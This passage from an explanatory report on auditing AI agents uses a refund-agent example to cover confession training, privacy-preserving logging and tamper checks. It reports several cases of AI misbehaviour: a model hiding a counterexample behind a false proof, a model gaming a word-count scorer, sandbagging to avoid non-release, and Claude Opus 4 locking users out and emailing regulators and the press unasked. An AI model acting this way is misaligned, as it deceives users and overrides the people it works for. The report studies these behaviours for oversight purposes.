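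### Training a model to confess

To identify deception, an investigator needs evidence of what information the agent had when it wrote its report, and the agent's written reasoning sometimes provides it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document describing its tests of the model, describes a training case in which a user asked for a proof of a mathematical statement. In its reasoning, the model found a counterexample and concluded that the statement was false. It considered telling the user, then produced a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. Someone who read only the answer might have taken it for an honest mistake.

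OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to disclose when they have not followed instructions. The model first answers the user as usual. It is then asked for a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

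The method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn the second reward. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking, so faking the answer earns more reward on average. Suppose a false confession would also deceive the scoring model half the time. If the scoring model accepts an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average, and the model can usually make its admission convincing by showing how it cheated.

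OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of disobeying instructions and then failing to confess. This is a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. The chance that the model fails to confess after it has misbehaved is 4.4% divided by the share of answers in which it misbehaved. The table shows how this chance varies, using invented rates of misbehaviour.

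| Answers with misbehaviour | Misbehaved and did not confess | Did not confess, given that it misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 88% |

The refund agent makes an excessive payment in one task in 10,000. If it never confessed to these payments, it would score 0.01% on OpenAI's measure, which looks far better than 4.4%. A regulator should therefore ask what share of known violations the agent confessed to.

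In an experiment reported by OpenAI, a model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak scoring model scored the results. The model learned to deceive the scorer by stating the required word count after each sentence, whatever the real length. The same scorer also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is encouraging, but anyone can check a word count once the failure is pointed out, and few violations are that easy to prove.

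In a follow-up using improved training, Barak and colleagues looked separately at cases with and without bad behaviour. Training made little difference when the model had nothing to confess. When it had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit a specific failure instead of only saying that it was unsure. Results worsened in a test of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. The model was told that the company would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under this limit.

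OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Almost all failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The method is therefore weakest against such errors, which are common in agents' work reports. A refund agent that has misread its limit can honestly report that it obeyed every instruction. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the rules it was asked about but not reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

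The tests also tempted the model to misbehave in its answer rather than giving it a reason to lie in its confession, so they don't show how it would behave if, for example, its instructions warned that the company would shut it down after an admission. For now, the refund company could use confessions to choose which tasks to review, but it should not leave a task out of its count of violations just because the model didn't confess.

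### Agents that contact authorities unasked

An agent may also come across wrongdoing by the people it works for. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were committing serious misconduct, and gave it command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under these conditions, the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to the media and the police.

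In one test, the model worked for a simulated drug company and found documents about a plan to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Its instructions told it to follow its conscience, even when that conflicted with normal procedures. When a user asked it a simple, loosely related question, the model e-mailed a detailed accusation to the US drug regulator and a government fraud hotline, with copies to the financial regulator and a news organisation, before the user could intervene.

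The card does not give a rate for such reports, but Anthropic searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases (14%) for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include other kinds of drastic action and depend on the scenarios Anthropic chose. Anthropic stresses that it saw whistleblowing only in tests that gave the model unusually broad access to tools and special instructions to take initiative.

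Later experiments found related behaviour in other settings. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* describes 128 scenarios from 16 fields, in which agents processed confidential documents under instructions such as to log problems internally. Open-source models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. That figure combines whistleblowing with leaking data and tampering with evidence, so it is only an upper bound on the rate of reports to authorities.

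An agent may also disclose its concerns to someone with no official role. *Why did my model do that* describes a test in which a model had to improve an e-mail seeking investment for a company. While reading the company's files, the model learned that the main customer used the product for mass surveillance. It sometimes added its concerns to the e-mail to the investor, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes only improved the text.

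*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should permit and train their internal agents to report misconduct through proper channels. As agents take over more research work, employees may no longer see enough of it to notice a theft or a broken safety rule, while the agents can read the files and messages involved. Employees who do notice misconduct risk their jobs and reputations by reporting it. Telling the user first may be unwise, because the user may be responsible. The essay acknowledges that thorough monitoring would leave less for a whistleblowing agent to find, so its argument is stronger where no monitor covers the same activity.

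The main objection is that the agent may be wrong. Anthropic says such reports may be appropriate in principle but warns that they can misfire when the agent has incomplete or misleading information. Even a careful agent could make many false accusations if it handles a million tasks a month. Suppose 20 of the refund agent's million monthly tasks contain real evidence of fraud by a shop, and the agent reports all of them. If it also wrongly accuses a shop in one task in 10,000, it will make about 100 false accusations, and about five out of six reports will be wrong.

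Other people can also exploit an agent that is willing to make accusations. A rival could send forged invoices to a shop's refund agent, hoping it will alert the police. An employee could plant false evidence to damage a colleague's career. Even an accurate report may expose customers' data or trade secrets to people who have no right to see them, and the agent cannot recall an e-mail it has sent to a journalist.

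Anthropic calls whistleblowing by its models unintended. According to a passage from its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, the company observed this behaviour only when the model worked inside an organisation that was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic advises against giving these models powerful tools where they may see apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. A bank's fraud department would find this advice hard to follow because its job is to examine such evidence.

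### A designated channel with human review

A company can let an agent raise concerns without letting it decide whom to contact. The agent would send its evidence to a designated internal channel, and trained staff would compare it with the logs before anyone informed an authority. A false accusation would take up some staff time but not immediately put a shop under investigation. The refund company's 120 monthly reports would take 60 hours to review at half an hour each.

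The agent could investigate before filing a report. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives the example of an agent that notices someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that the old cases gave unreliable results, and that better ones have replaced them, so it files no report. The essay proposes that an agent should also weigh how serious the matter is, whether a person might have context that it lacks, and whether its inquiries would alert a suspect.

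An agent that suspects its user may need to hide its notes and reasoning from that user, but a private workspace could also help a misbehaving agent conceal its actions. The essay proposes keeping this material hidden from the user but open to monitors and reviewers. It also calls for testing how reliable agents' reports are, so that reviewers know how much weight to give them.

An internal channel fails if the managers who control it are responsible for the misconduct. An outside authority could run its own channel, but it would have to handle many unreliable reports. Even a single genuine e-mail, like OpenAI's to Services Australia, can go unnoticed for more than a day. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open when an agent should report outside the company and what it should do if no approved channel exists.

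A 2025 proposal for shared AI agent infrastructure includes a system through which both agents and people could report incidents. It would provide tools for collecting evidence and filing reports, filters to remove spurious reports, and methods for analysing and answering large numbers of them. Existing reporting programmes for AI incidents are designed for people. Agents could add reports about effects of other agents that those agents' deployers cannot see. For example, if one company's agent passes harmful instructions to another company's agent, the first company may never learn what happened next, while the second agent may have received the message and seen its effects.

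Such reports would be particularly useful for agents that people run on their own hardware, because no deployer holds their logs. For example, a shop's agent could report that an unknown agent had submitted hundreds of false refund claims. If the report was anonymous, investigators might have little to pursue. Attackers could also flood the system with convincing false reports to distract officials from a real incident. The proposal suggests linking each report to a verified identity, which would make large-scale abuse harder, though an honest agent could still be mistaken.

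The refund company could begin with a short form where the agent enters the task number, the relevant log entries, the rule it thinks someone has broken, and what it could not confirm. The company should record when the agent submits the form and when an employee first reads it, because an authority might count a reporting deadline from either time.

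## What reporting costs in privacy, and how to reduce it

The log of one disputed refund may include the shopper's address, the reason for the return and anything else the shopper put in the email. An authority that collects such records to protect people also exposes those people to new harms. How serious these harms are depends on what the log contains, who can access it and how much of it the authority needs.

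### What a log gives away

An agent's tool calls can reveal personal facts even to someone who never sees the conversation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, invented 1,000 users with 17 known attributes each and had an agent carry out four tasks for each user, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. They showed only the tool calls to four language models and asked them to guess the attributes. The models got 17.97% right when they saw no calls, 26.25% when they saw the calls from a single task, and 32.77% when they saw the calls from all four. Most of the evidence came from the details the agent sent to its tools and the results it received. In one example, map lookups and the requested travel times and means of transport hinted at where a user lived and at their health condition and religion.

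These gains are modest, and the models almost never recovered specific identifiers (35 correct guesses out of 16,000). But the researchers had kept personal identifiers and irrelevant sensitive facts out of the tasks, and real customers are less careful to leave them out.

A log also contains information about people who never chose to use the agent. A customer who tells a shop that a dress no longer fits after surgery may not know that an agent will read the message or that another company will store it. If the agent searches the shop's inbox, its log may also hold messages from employees and suppliers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, login details and private records to developers or auditors who do not need them.

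The shop also has confidential information to protect, since a competitor could learn from its refunds which products customers return and how much the shop will pay to settle a complaint. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the exposure of a recognisable company's unannounced product plans among the privacy harms Anthropic tries to prevent when it shares usage data.

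### Collection, breach, reuse and disclosure in court

Once a company or authority has collected a log, its own staff can read it, thieves may steal it, another branch of the state may want it for a different purpose, and an opponent in a lawsuit may demand it. Encryption helps against thieves but not against a court order. A legal limit on use restrains officials, but thieves will ignore it. The only way to protect against all four risks is not to have the record.

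A court can override a company's plans to delete data, as happened in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI opposed a request in January 2025 to preserve users' chat logs, arguing that this was disproportionate and conflicted with its retention policies. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve them in May. In June, according to Law360, District Judge Sidney Stein ruled that OpenAI had to keep preserving them.

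The publishers then asked for the logs so that experts could study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed false statements to the newspaper. Wang ordered OpenAI to provide 20 million logs with identities removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers, but Wang rejected this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

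According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein relied on three protections for users: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identities, and an existing protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the limit excluded nearly all of them. But in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

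The publishers had a legitimate need for the outputs, because they could hardly test their claims without them. But the users were not parties to the case, and most of their conversations presumably had nothing to do with newspapers. The refund company faces the same risk if it keeps logs for its regulator. Although it promises to delete them after 30 days, a court could order it to keep them longer.

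Fear of a breach had more influence on the US Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report stock-market orders and trades to this database so that regulators can reconstruct market events. The database is a useful parallel for agents because each broker, like each company in an agent's chain of tools, sees only part of what happened.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, has reduced the personal data in the trail. In 2020 it stopped requiring actual social security numbers and full birth dates, according to Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*. In February 2025 it also exempted the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. It did so because criminals might use these details after a breach to impersonate a customer or broker and get into an account, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes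 Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025).

Brokers still had to send a transformed version of each social security number. The SEC wrote that this had proved "an effective means of uniquely and consistently identifying customers", and that the benefits of collecting names, addresses and birth years no longer justified the risks. In *Eliminating All PII from CAT*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, supported removing the remaining personal data. A January 2026 amendment removed names, addresses, birth years and social security numbers from the reporting plan, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026).

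The SEC concluded that it could follow one investor's trades across several brokers without holding the investor's name. The brokers still know their customers, so an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern can ask a broker for the name. A refund regulator could likewise follow one shopper across several shops without holding the shopper's name, and ask a shop for it if a pattern looked suspicious.

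Reuse by the state could easily become an issue with agents' logs, though it was not the issue in either case. Tax officials might want the refund company's payment records, and the police might want a shopper's address. An authority that is not bound by a limit on reuse, as the AI Office is, could pass a log to officials who would never have had the power to collect it themselves.

### Data-protection law and contracts against storage

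Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a specific purpose for holding personal data. It may collect only what that purpose requires and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. Investigators would prefer the company to keep more, because nobody can fully predict which data an investigation will need.

The refund agent probably falls outside the AI Act's logging duties, which would otherwise settle part of this conflict. The company would therefore need another reason to keep logs, such as the need to find and correct wrong payments. That could justify keeping amounts and limits for several months, but it would be harder to justify keeping every shopper's message that long.

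The regulation does not apply to anonymous data, but few logs qualify. Anthropic assesses its data releases against three criteria in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. The criteria are that nobody can single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about that person. A monthly total for 10,000 shops would normally pass, but a list of one shopper's refunds with dates and amounts could fail even without a name, because the shop could match it with its own orders.

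Some contracts go further and forbid storage altogether. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) analysed a million Claude conversations but excluded Anthropic's business customers, including those with "Zero Retention" terms. Two years later, Anthropic's first studies with outside researchers also left out data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers. An authority relying on such research would learn little about the agents that businesses run for their own customers.

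In the refund example, the shops that forbid logging account for 80,000 refunds a month. If their rate of excessive refunds matches the other shops', the company misses 20 excessive refunds a month. If their rate is twice as high, it misses 40. The company cannot tell from its logs which rate is correct.

The company could negotiate a narrow exception that lets it store the amount, limit, time and order number of any refund above the limit, instead of only counting these refunds as they happen. At the rate in the logged shops, this would affect one refund in 4,000. A shop that refuses could keep the full log on its own system and release records when an authority lawfully demands them. That would avoid creating one large central database, but investigators would have to collect evidence from many shops, some of which might have lost it.

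### From collecting less to showing a need

An authority can reduce the loss of privacy in six steps. The table shows how they apply to the refund agent, starting with the data the company never needs to collect.

| Step | What the refund company could do | What the authority gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Record that a refund exceeded the limit, without the shopper's message | Some evidence of why it happened |
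| Keep it for less time | Delete messages after 60 days and payment records after six months | Evidence about faults found late |
| Aggregate | Send monthly counts | Details of individual cases |
| Remove identities | Replace shops' and shoppers' names with codes | The ability to contact them directly |
| Limit queries | Answer a fixed set of questions each month | Freedom to follow up at once |
| Release identified records only when needed | Send the full records of the 22 refunds that followed November's change of limits | Speed, because someone must approve the request |

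Collecting less data often means recording the result of a comparison instead of the data behind it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on automated workflows that sometimes processed the wrong customer's records. To repair the fault, an engineer needs to know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not who that customer is. The researchers compared 15 ways of preparing the logs. For each, a program tried to repair the faults using the log, and a simulated attacker tried to identify the customer.

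| How the log was prepared | Faulty cases with correct output after attempted repair | Runs in which the attacker identified the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out text that looks like an identifier | 140 of 210 | 225 of 240 |
| Delete the fields that hold identities | 140 of 210 | 221 of 240 |
| State only whether the owners match | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |
| Use codes that change with each run | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |

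Ordinary redaction did badly on both measures. It removed the evidence needed for the repair and left encoded copies of the customer's e-mail address elsewhere in the log. This casts some doubt on how well removing identities protected privacy in the OpenAI case, although OpenAI may have used a more thorough method.

The two zeros also have limits. Xu and colleagues used invented customers, and they had designed the codes to cover every form in which an identity appeared. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs with any of the 15 methods. Similarly, someone who knows that only one shop had 6,212 tasks in November can identify it from that number without seeing its name. In the study, removing certain counts stopped the attack on the version that stated only whether the owners matched, and did not affect the repairs.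 But a second, independently written program repaired only 39 of another 42 faults with that version, compared with all 42 with codes.

Deleting records sooner makes it harder to investigate faults that are discovered late, like the one in the Medicare portal case. The refund company can reduce this problem by deleting messages sooner than payment records, which contain less private material and let the regulator answer its main question.

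Totals can expose individuals too. Anthropic gives the example of a report that rates 100 conversations as 70% "low" in frustration and 29% "medium". The third category is left out because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation was "high". Answers to separate questions can also expose individuals when combined. If a regulator asks for the number of excessive refunds at all shops and then at all shops except one, the difference is that shop's number. Someone therefore has to review the questions together, including those from different officials.

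For the last step, the authority would state which rule it is investigating, which records it needs and why the counts are not enough. A judge or an official outside the investigation would have to approve the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires, and for limits on purpose, access and retention. The publishers spent months arguing over OpenAI's logs, so an authority would also need a faster route for emergencies, with a review afterwards.

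### Clio and what it cannot guarantee

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, summarises large numbers of conversations without anyone having to read them. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then removes descriptions that still contain private information.

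Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It identified those topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

However, Clio sets no mathematical limit on what its output could reveal about one person. It depends on models following instructions to omit private details. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text and rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that these layers can fail together, exposing the medical history in up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted.

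Anthropic considers such an attack on its live system possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from data it planned to publish. They identified none, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not adequately test their kind of attack. The live system may still be much harder to attack than the copy, but neither result is a guarantee. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which would protect people better but also hide more of the rare behaviour.

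Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Three outside research groups, including METR, used the system in 2026 to study about 250,000 conversations each, and received only grouped results. In *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic reports that poorly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. If a question required the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model would name one even where none existed. A regulator that asked what the refund agent had done wrong in each task could therefore receive a million reported faults, even if the agent had handled many of the tasks correctly.

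### Adding noise

Differential privacy provides the guarantee that Clio lacks. It adds random noise to a result so that the result would be almost as likely if any one contributor's data were missing. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one contributor, and for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

At ε = 1, one contributor can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

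*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with this kind of guarantee. The system adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the groups and picks out their common keywords. A model then writes each summary from the keywords alone, so private text cannot pass straight into it. The overlap between the system's topics and those from a simpler version of Clio without noise was 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

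Even the strictest setting of Liu and colleagues' system was not very strict, with a total ε of 5 across all steps, compared with 17 at the weakest setting. The privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person with many conversations. The loss of topics matters more to a regulator than the quality of the remaining summaries, because an unusual danger is likely to be in a small group.

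Google combines noise with secure hardware, which encrypts data in memory so that the system's operator cannot read it. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe how phones encrypt data before uploading it. A key service releases the decryption keys only to approved programs running on the secure hardware. A model running on that hardware can sort text into categories, and the system releases only totals with added noise. The system also limits how often it can reuse an upload, and the keys expire.

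Cheu and colleagues guarantee privacy for one upload rather than one person, and warn that the size or timing of encrypted data might still reveal information. Tandon (2026), in slides about the same system, gives ε = 1 per user for discovering which labels occur in the data. A regulator could use such a system to obtain the refund agent's counts without anyone reading the shops' mail. The company would still need a separate log, because the system would not let the regulator examine a surprising refund.

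### Twelve serious events

Suppose the refund agent pays money to complete strangers 12 times in one month, once each at 12 different shops. The company wants to report this with ε = 1, using Laplace noise, the standard choice for counts. The amount of noise depends on the most that one customer could change the total:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (largest change from one customer) / ε

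If the company counts affected shops, each shop can change the total by at most one. If it counts events instead and allows up to 100 per shop, each shop can change the total by up to 100, even though no shop had more than one event that month.

| | Affected customers | Events, up to 100 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 141 |
| Range of the reported figure, 95% of the time | 9 to 15 | −288 to 312 |
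| Chance of reporting at least 6 | 99.9% | 53% |
| Same chance if nothing had happened | 0.1% | 47% |

A regulator would almost certainly notice the problem from the number of affected customers, but could barely distinguish this month from one with no serious events if it saw only the number of events. Noise of 141 is enough to hide a dozen events, though it would hardly matter in a total of several hundred thousand.

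If all 12 payments came from one shop, counting customers would give a true count of one, which the noise would probably hide. The company could count up to three events per shop, but that would raise the noise's standard deviation to 4.2 and still include only three of that shop's 12 payments.

Each additional report weakens the privacy guarantee. If the company uses ε = 1 every month, the guarantee for the whole year weakens to ε = 12, which in the worst case lets one shop's data make a set of results about 163,000 times as likely. To keep ε = 1 for the year, the company would have to use ε = 1/12 for each monthly report. The noise in each report would then have a standard deviation of 17, which would again hide the 12 affected customers.

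Differential privacy therefore suits common behaviour and figures that many people will see. Rare and serious harms need confidential event reports, with codes in place of names where possible. The noisy count can still help to check whether those reports are complete. If it suggests about 12 affected shops and the company has reported only three, the regulator has a reason to ask about the others.

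### Routine access by the state

The case for giving the state routine access to records is strongest for harms that no single company can see. If officials must show a specific suspicion before they receive any data, they cannot find a pattern that nobody suspects. Chan and colleagues add that one agent may provide both financial and legal services, which different agencies usually regulate, so each agency might see only part of a problem. Some harms also develop so slowly that an authority would have to follow the use of agents for years to notice them. The audit trail lets US regulators look across the stock market in this way without waiting for a complaint.

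The main argument against routine access is that it puts everyone at risk to investigate a few. The shoppers in the refund agent's logs have done nothing suspicious and have not agreed to share their messages with officials. A central collection would attract thieves, and a later government might use it for purposes its creators never intended. Routine access could also leave less evidence, because more shops might forbid logging. The SEC had a legitimate reason to watch the whole market but still decided that holding investors' names was not worth the risk.

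These arguments support routine access to counts and coded records, but not to names and messages. With codes for 12 shops and the times and amounts of the payments, the refund regulator could see that the agent had made the same error at each shop, then request the messages from those 12 cases. The argument for collecting logs that identify people in advance would be stronger if companies often deleted evidence or delayed its release until investigators could no longer use it.

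## Checking reports for tampering, omission and gaming

The refund company's November report gives 80 excessive refunds out of 320,000 logged. The regulator has only the company's word for this. The figure could be false in five ways, and each needs its own check. Several of the checks use the ledger of the payment processor, which moves the money for the shops.

| How a report can be false | Example from the refund agent | Main check | What the check leaves open |
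|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | An employee changes an 80-dollar refund to 40 dollars in the log | Chained hashes, with the latest one held by an outsider | Entries that were false from the start |
| Omitted records | The log has no entry for the payment | Comparison with the processor's ledger | Actions that left no trace with anyone else |
| Wrong computation | The counting program skips some shops | Attestation | Whether the data and the program were right |
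| Convenient definitions and exposures | The company relabels refunds as "goodwill credits" | Definitions fixed in advance, and an audit of borderline cases | Harms that nobody thought to define |
| Behaviour that changes under observation | The agent is more careful in a test shop than in real ones | Comparison of tests with ordinary use | The reason for any difference |

### Altered records

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an employee changes an $80 refund to $40, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute the hash in every later entry.

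Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how well a hash chain detects tampering. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries, and the chain exposed the changes at nine. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also missed every "fork", in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different readers. Their full system also groups entries into batches of 100 and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. This system exposed every change and every fork.

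The published hash is essential because a company that controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' use of tools, acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere would expose such a rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that even if a log accepts only new entries, readers still have to trust the operator if the operator runs it.

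The refund company could send its latest hash to the regulator every hour. The hash would reveal nothing about the shoppers, but the company could no longer change older entries unnoticed. It could still change anything written since it last sent a hash, which is up to about 42,000 steps at 30 million steps a month. Publishing the hashes on a blockchain instead would cost about 690 dollars a month at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues project. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between parties who never agreed on an outsider to trust. The refund company and its regulator can agree on one, so an automated mailbox or a timestamping service would be enough.

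A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a product of this kind, recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the receipt where the agent cannot reach it. Even if the agent gained access to its log, it could not forge an entry. The company's staff might still hold the key, so this protects better against the agent than against the company. Kainan and Hershman, who use signatures in their own design, point out that a valid signature does not show that a record is true or complete, and does not stop anyone from deleting the record.

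Operators can delete private data and still keep a chained log. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so it still verifies after the operator erases old content and logs the erasure as a new entry. The refund company could delete shoppers' messages after 60 days and still show that it had not altered the remaining record of each payment.

### Omitted records

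A hash chain can detect later changes to a record, but not false statements or omissions made when the record was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

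Software can also leave events out of its records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the software rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second record.

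Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records either. One of three models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that reading a log cannot establish whether it is complete. For the refund agent, the proof compares two possible months. In one, the agent makes 80 excessive refunds and the software logs all of them. In the other, the agent makes 81 and the software fails to log one. The two logs are identical, so no method that reads only the log can tell the months apart. To confirm a claim about everything an agent did, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as a record that the company does not write. Disproving such a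 claim is easier. One confirmed refund of 80 dollars at a shop with a 50-dollar limit disproves "the agent never exceeds the limit", even if half the log is missing.

The second record that Dai and colleagues kept covered every message between the agent's software and the model, every program that ran and every file that changed. They compared it with the agent's own record, counting anything missing from the agent's record as an omission and anything that appeared only there as an invention or a rewrite. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set of log formats, the comparison would have wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with the exemptions named beforehand. An authority should therefore expect false alarms when it first applies such a comparison to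 a new kind of log.

The comparison also depends on where the second record comes from. In one test, the researchers changed a failed result into a successful one before the model saw it, so the recorded messages contained the same falsehood as the agent's log. Only the record of how the program had ended showed the failure. Similarly, if the refund agent's payment tool wrongly reported a refund of 40 dollars, the agent's log and self-report would both show 40, but the processor's ledger would still show 80.

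The ledger also covers the 2,000 shops that forbid the refund company from logging. An auditor who also had a history of those shops' limits could find their excessive refunds, which the company can only estimate. In Zhao's worked example, the separate records come from other departments of the same firm. Such records would help against a faulty agent but much less against a dishonest company, so the auditor should get the ledger directly from the processor.

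Suppose that 1% of payments are missing from the log. An auditor draws 300 payments at random from the processor's ledger and looks for each one in the log. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − share missing)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The auditor has to draw the sample from the ledger, because a sample from the log would contain only logged payments. The sample should leave out payments at shops that forbid logging, since those are missing from the log for a known reason. The auditor should draw it only after the company has deposited the hash of its log, so that the company cannot fill the gaps afterwards.

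If the auditor finds no gap in a sample of 300 payments, up to about 1% of the 320,000 payments, or 3,200, could still be missing. A company that wanted to deceive the regulator would remove only the payments that look bad. If it deleted all 80 excessive refunds, which are 0.025% of payments, a sample of 300 would have only a 7% chance of including one of them. The auditor would need to sample about 12,000 payments to raise that chance to 95%. Since both records are digital, software could match all 320,000 by payment number. Sampling is more useful for records that a person has to read, such as e-mails.

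When an action has no counterparty, such as one sub-agent passing a task to another inside the company, an auditor can look for gaps in the usual pattern of events. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, trained a statistical model on 8,000 normal sequences of agent activity. In their own tests, it detected 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for a simple check on the number of events. It missed omissions mainly when the agents did something new, such as retrying a task in an unfamiliar way, so an agent's most unusual actions may be the hardest to find with this method.

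### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap method described earlier for two monitors also works with a counterparty's list. Suppose the refund company finds 40 refunds to the wrong person in a month, the processor finds 30 through customers' disputes, and 20 are on both lists:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different refunds, so about 10 are on neither. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to 70.

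As with the monitors, the estimate is valid only if the company and the processor detect refunds independently. A customer who complains to both makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Both may also miss some refunds. If a stranger keeps the money and the rightful customer never notices, no one complains. With 40 such cases, the true total would be 100, but the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60.

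Poor matching has the opposite effect. If five of the 20 shared refunds have different numbers in the two systems and the auditor fails to match them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. The company could also manipulate the estimate by copying the 10 refunds it had missed from the processor's list. Its own list would then have 50 refunds, the overlap would be 30, and the estimate would fall to 50, making the company's list look complete. Each side should therefore submit its list before seeing the other's.

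### Cruise and Hugging Face

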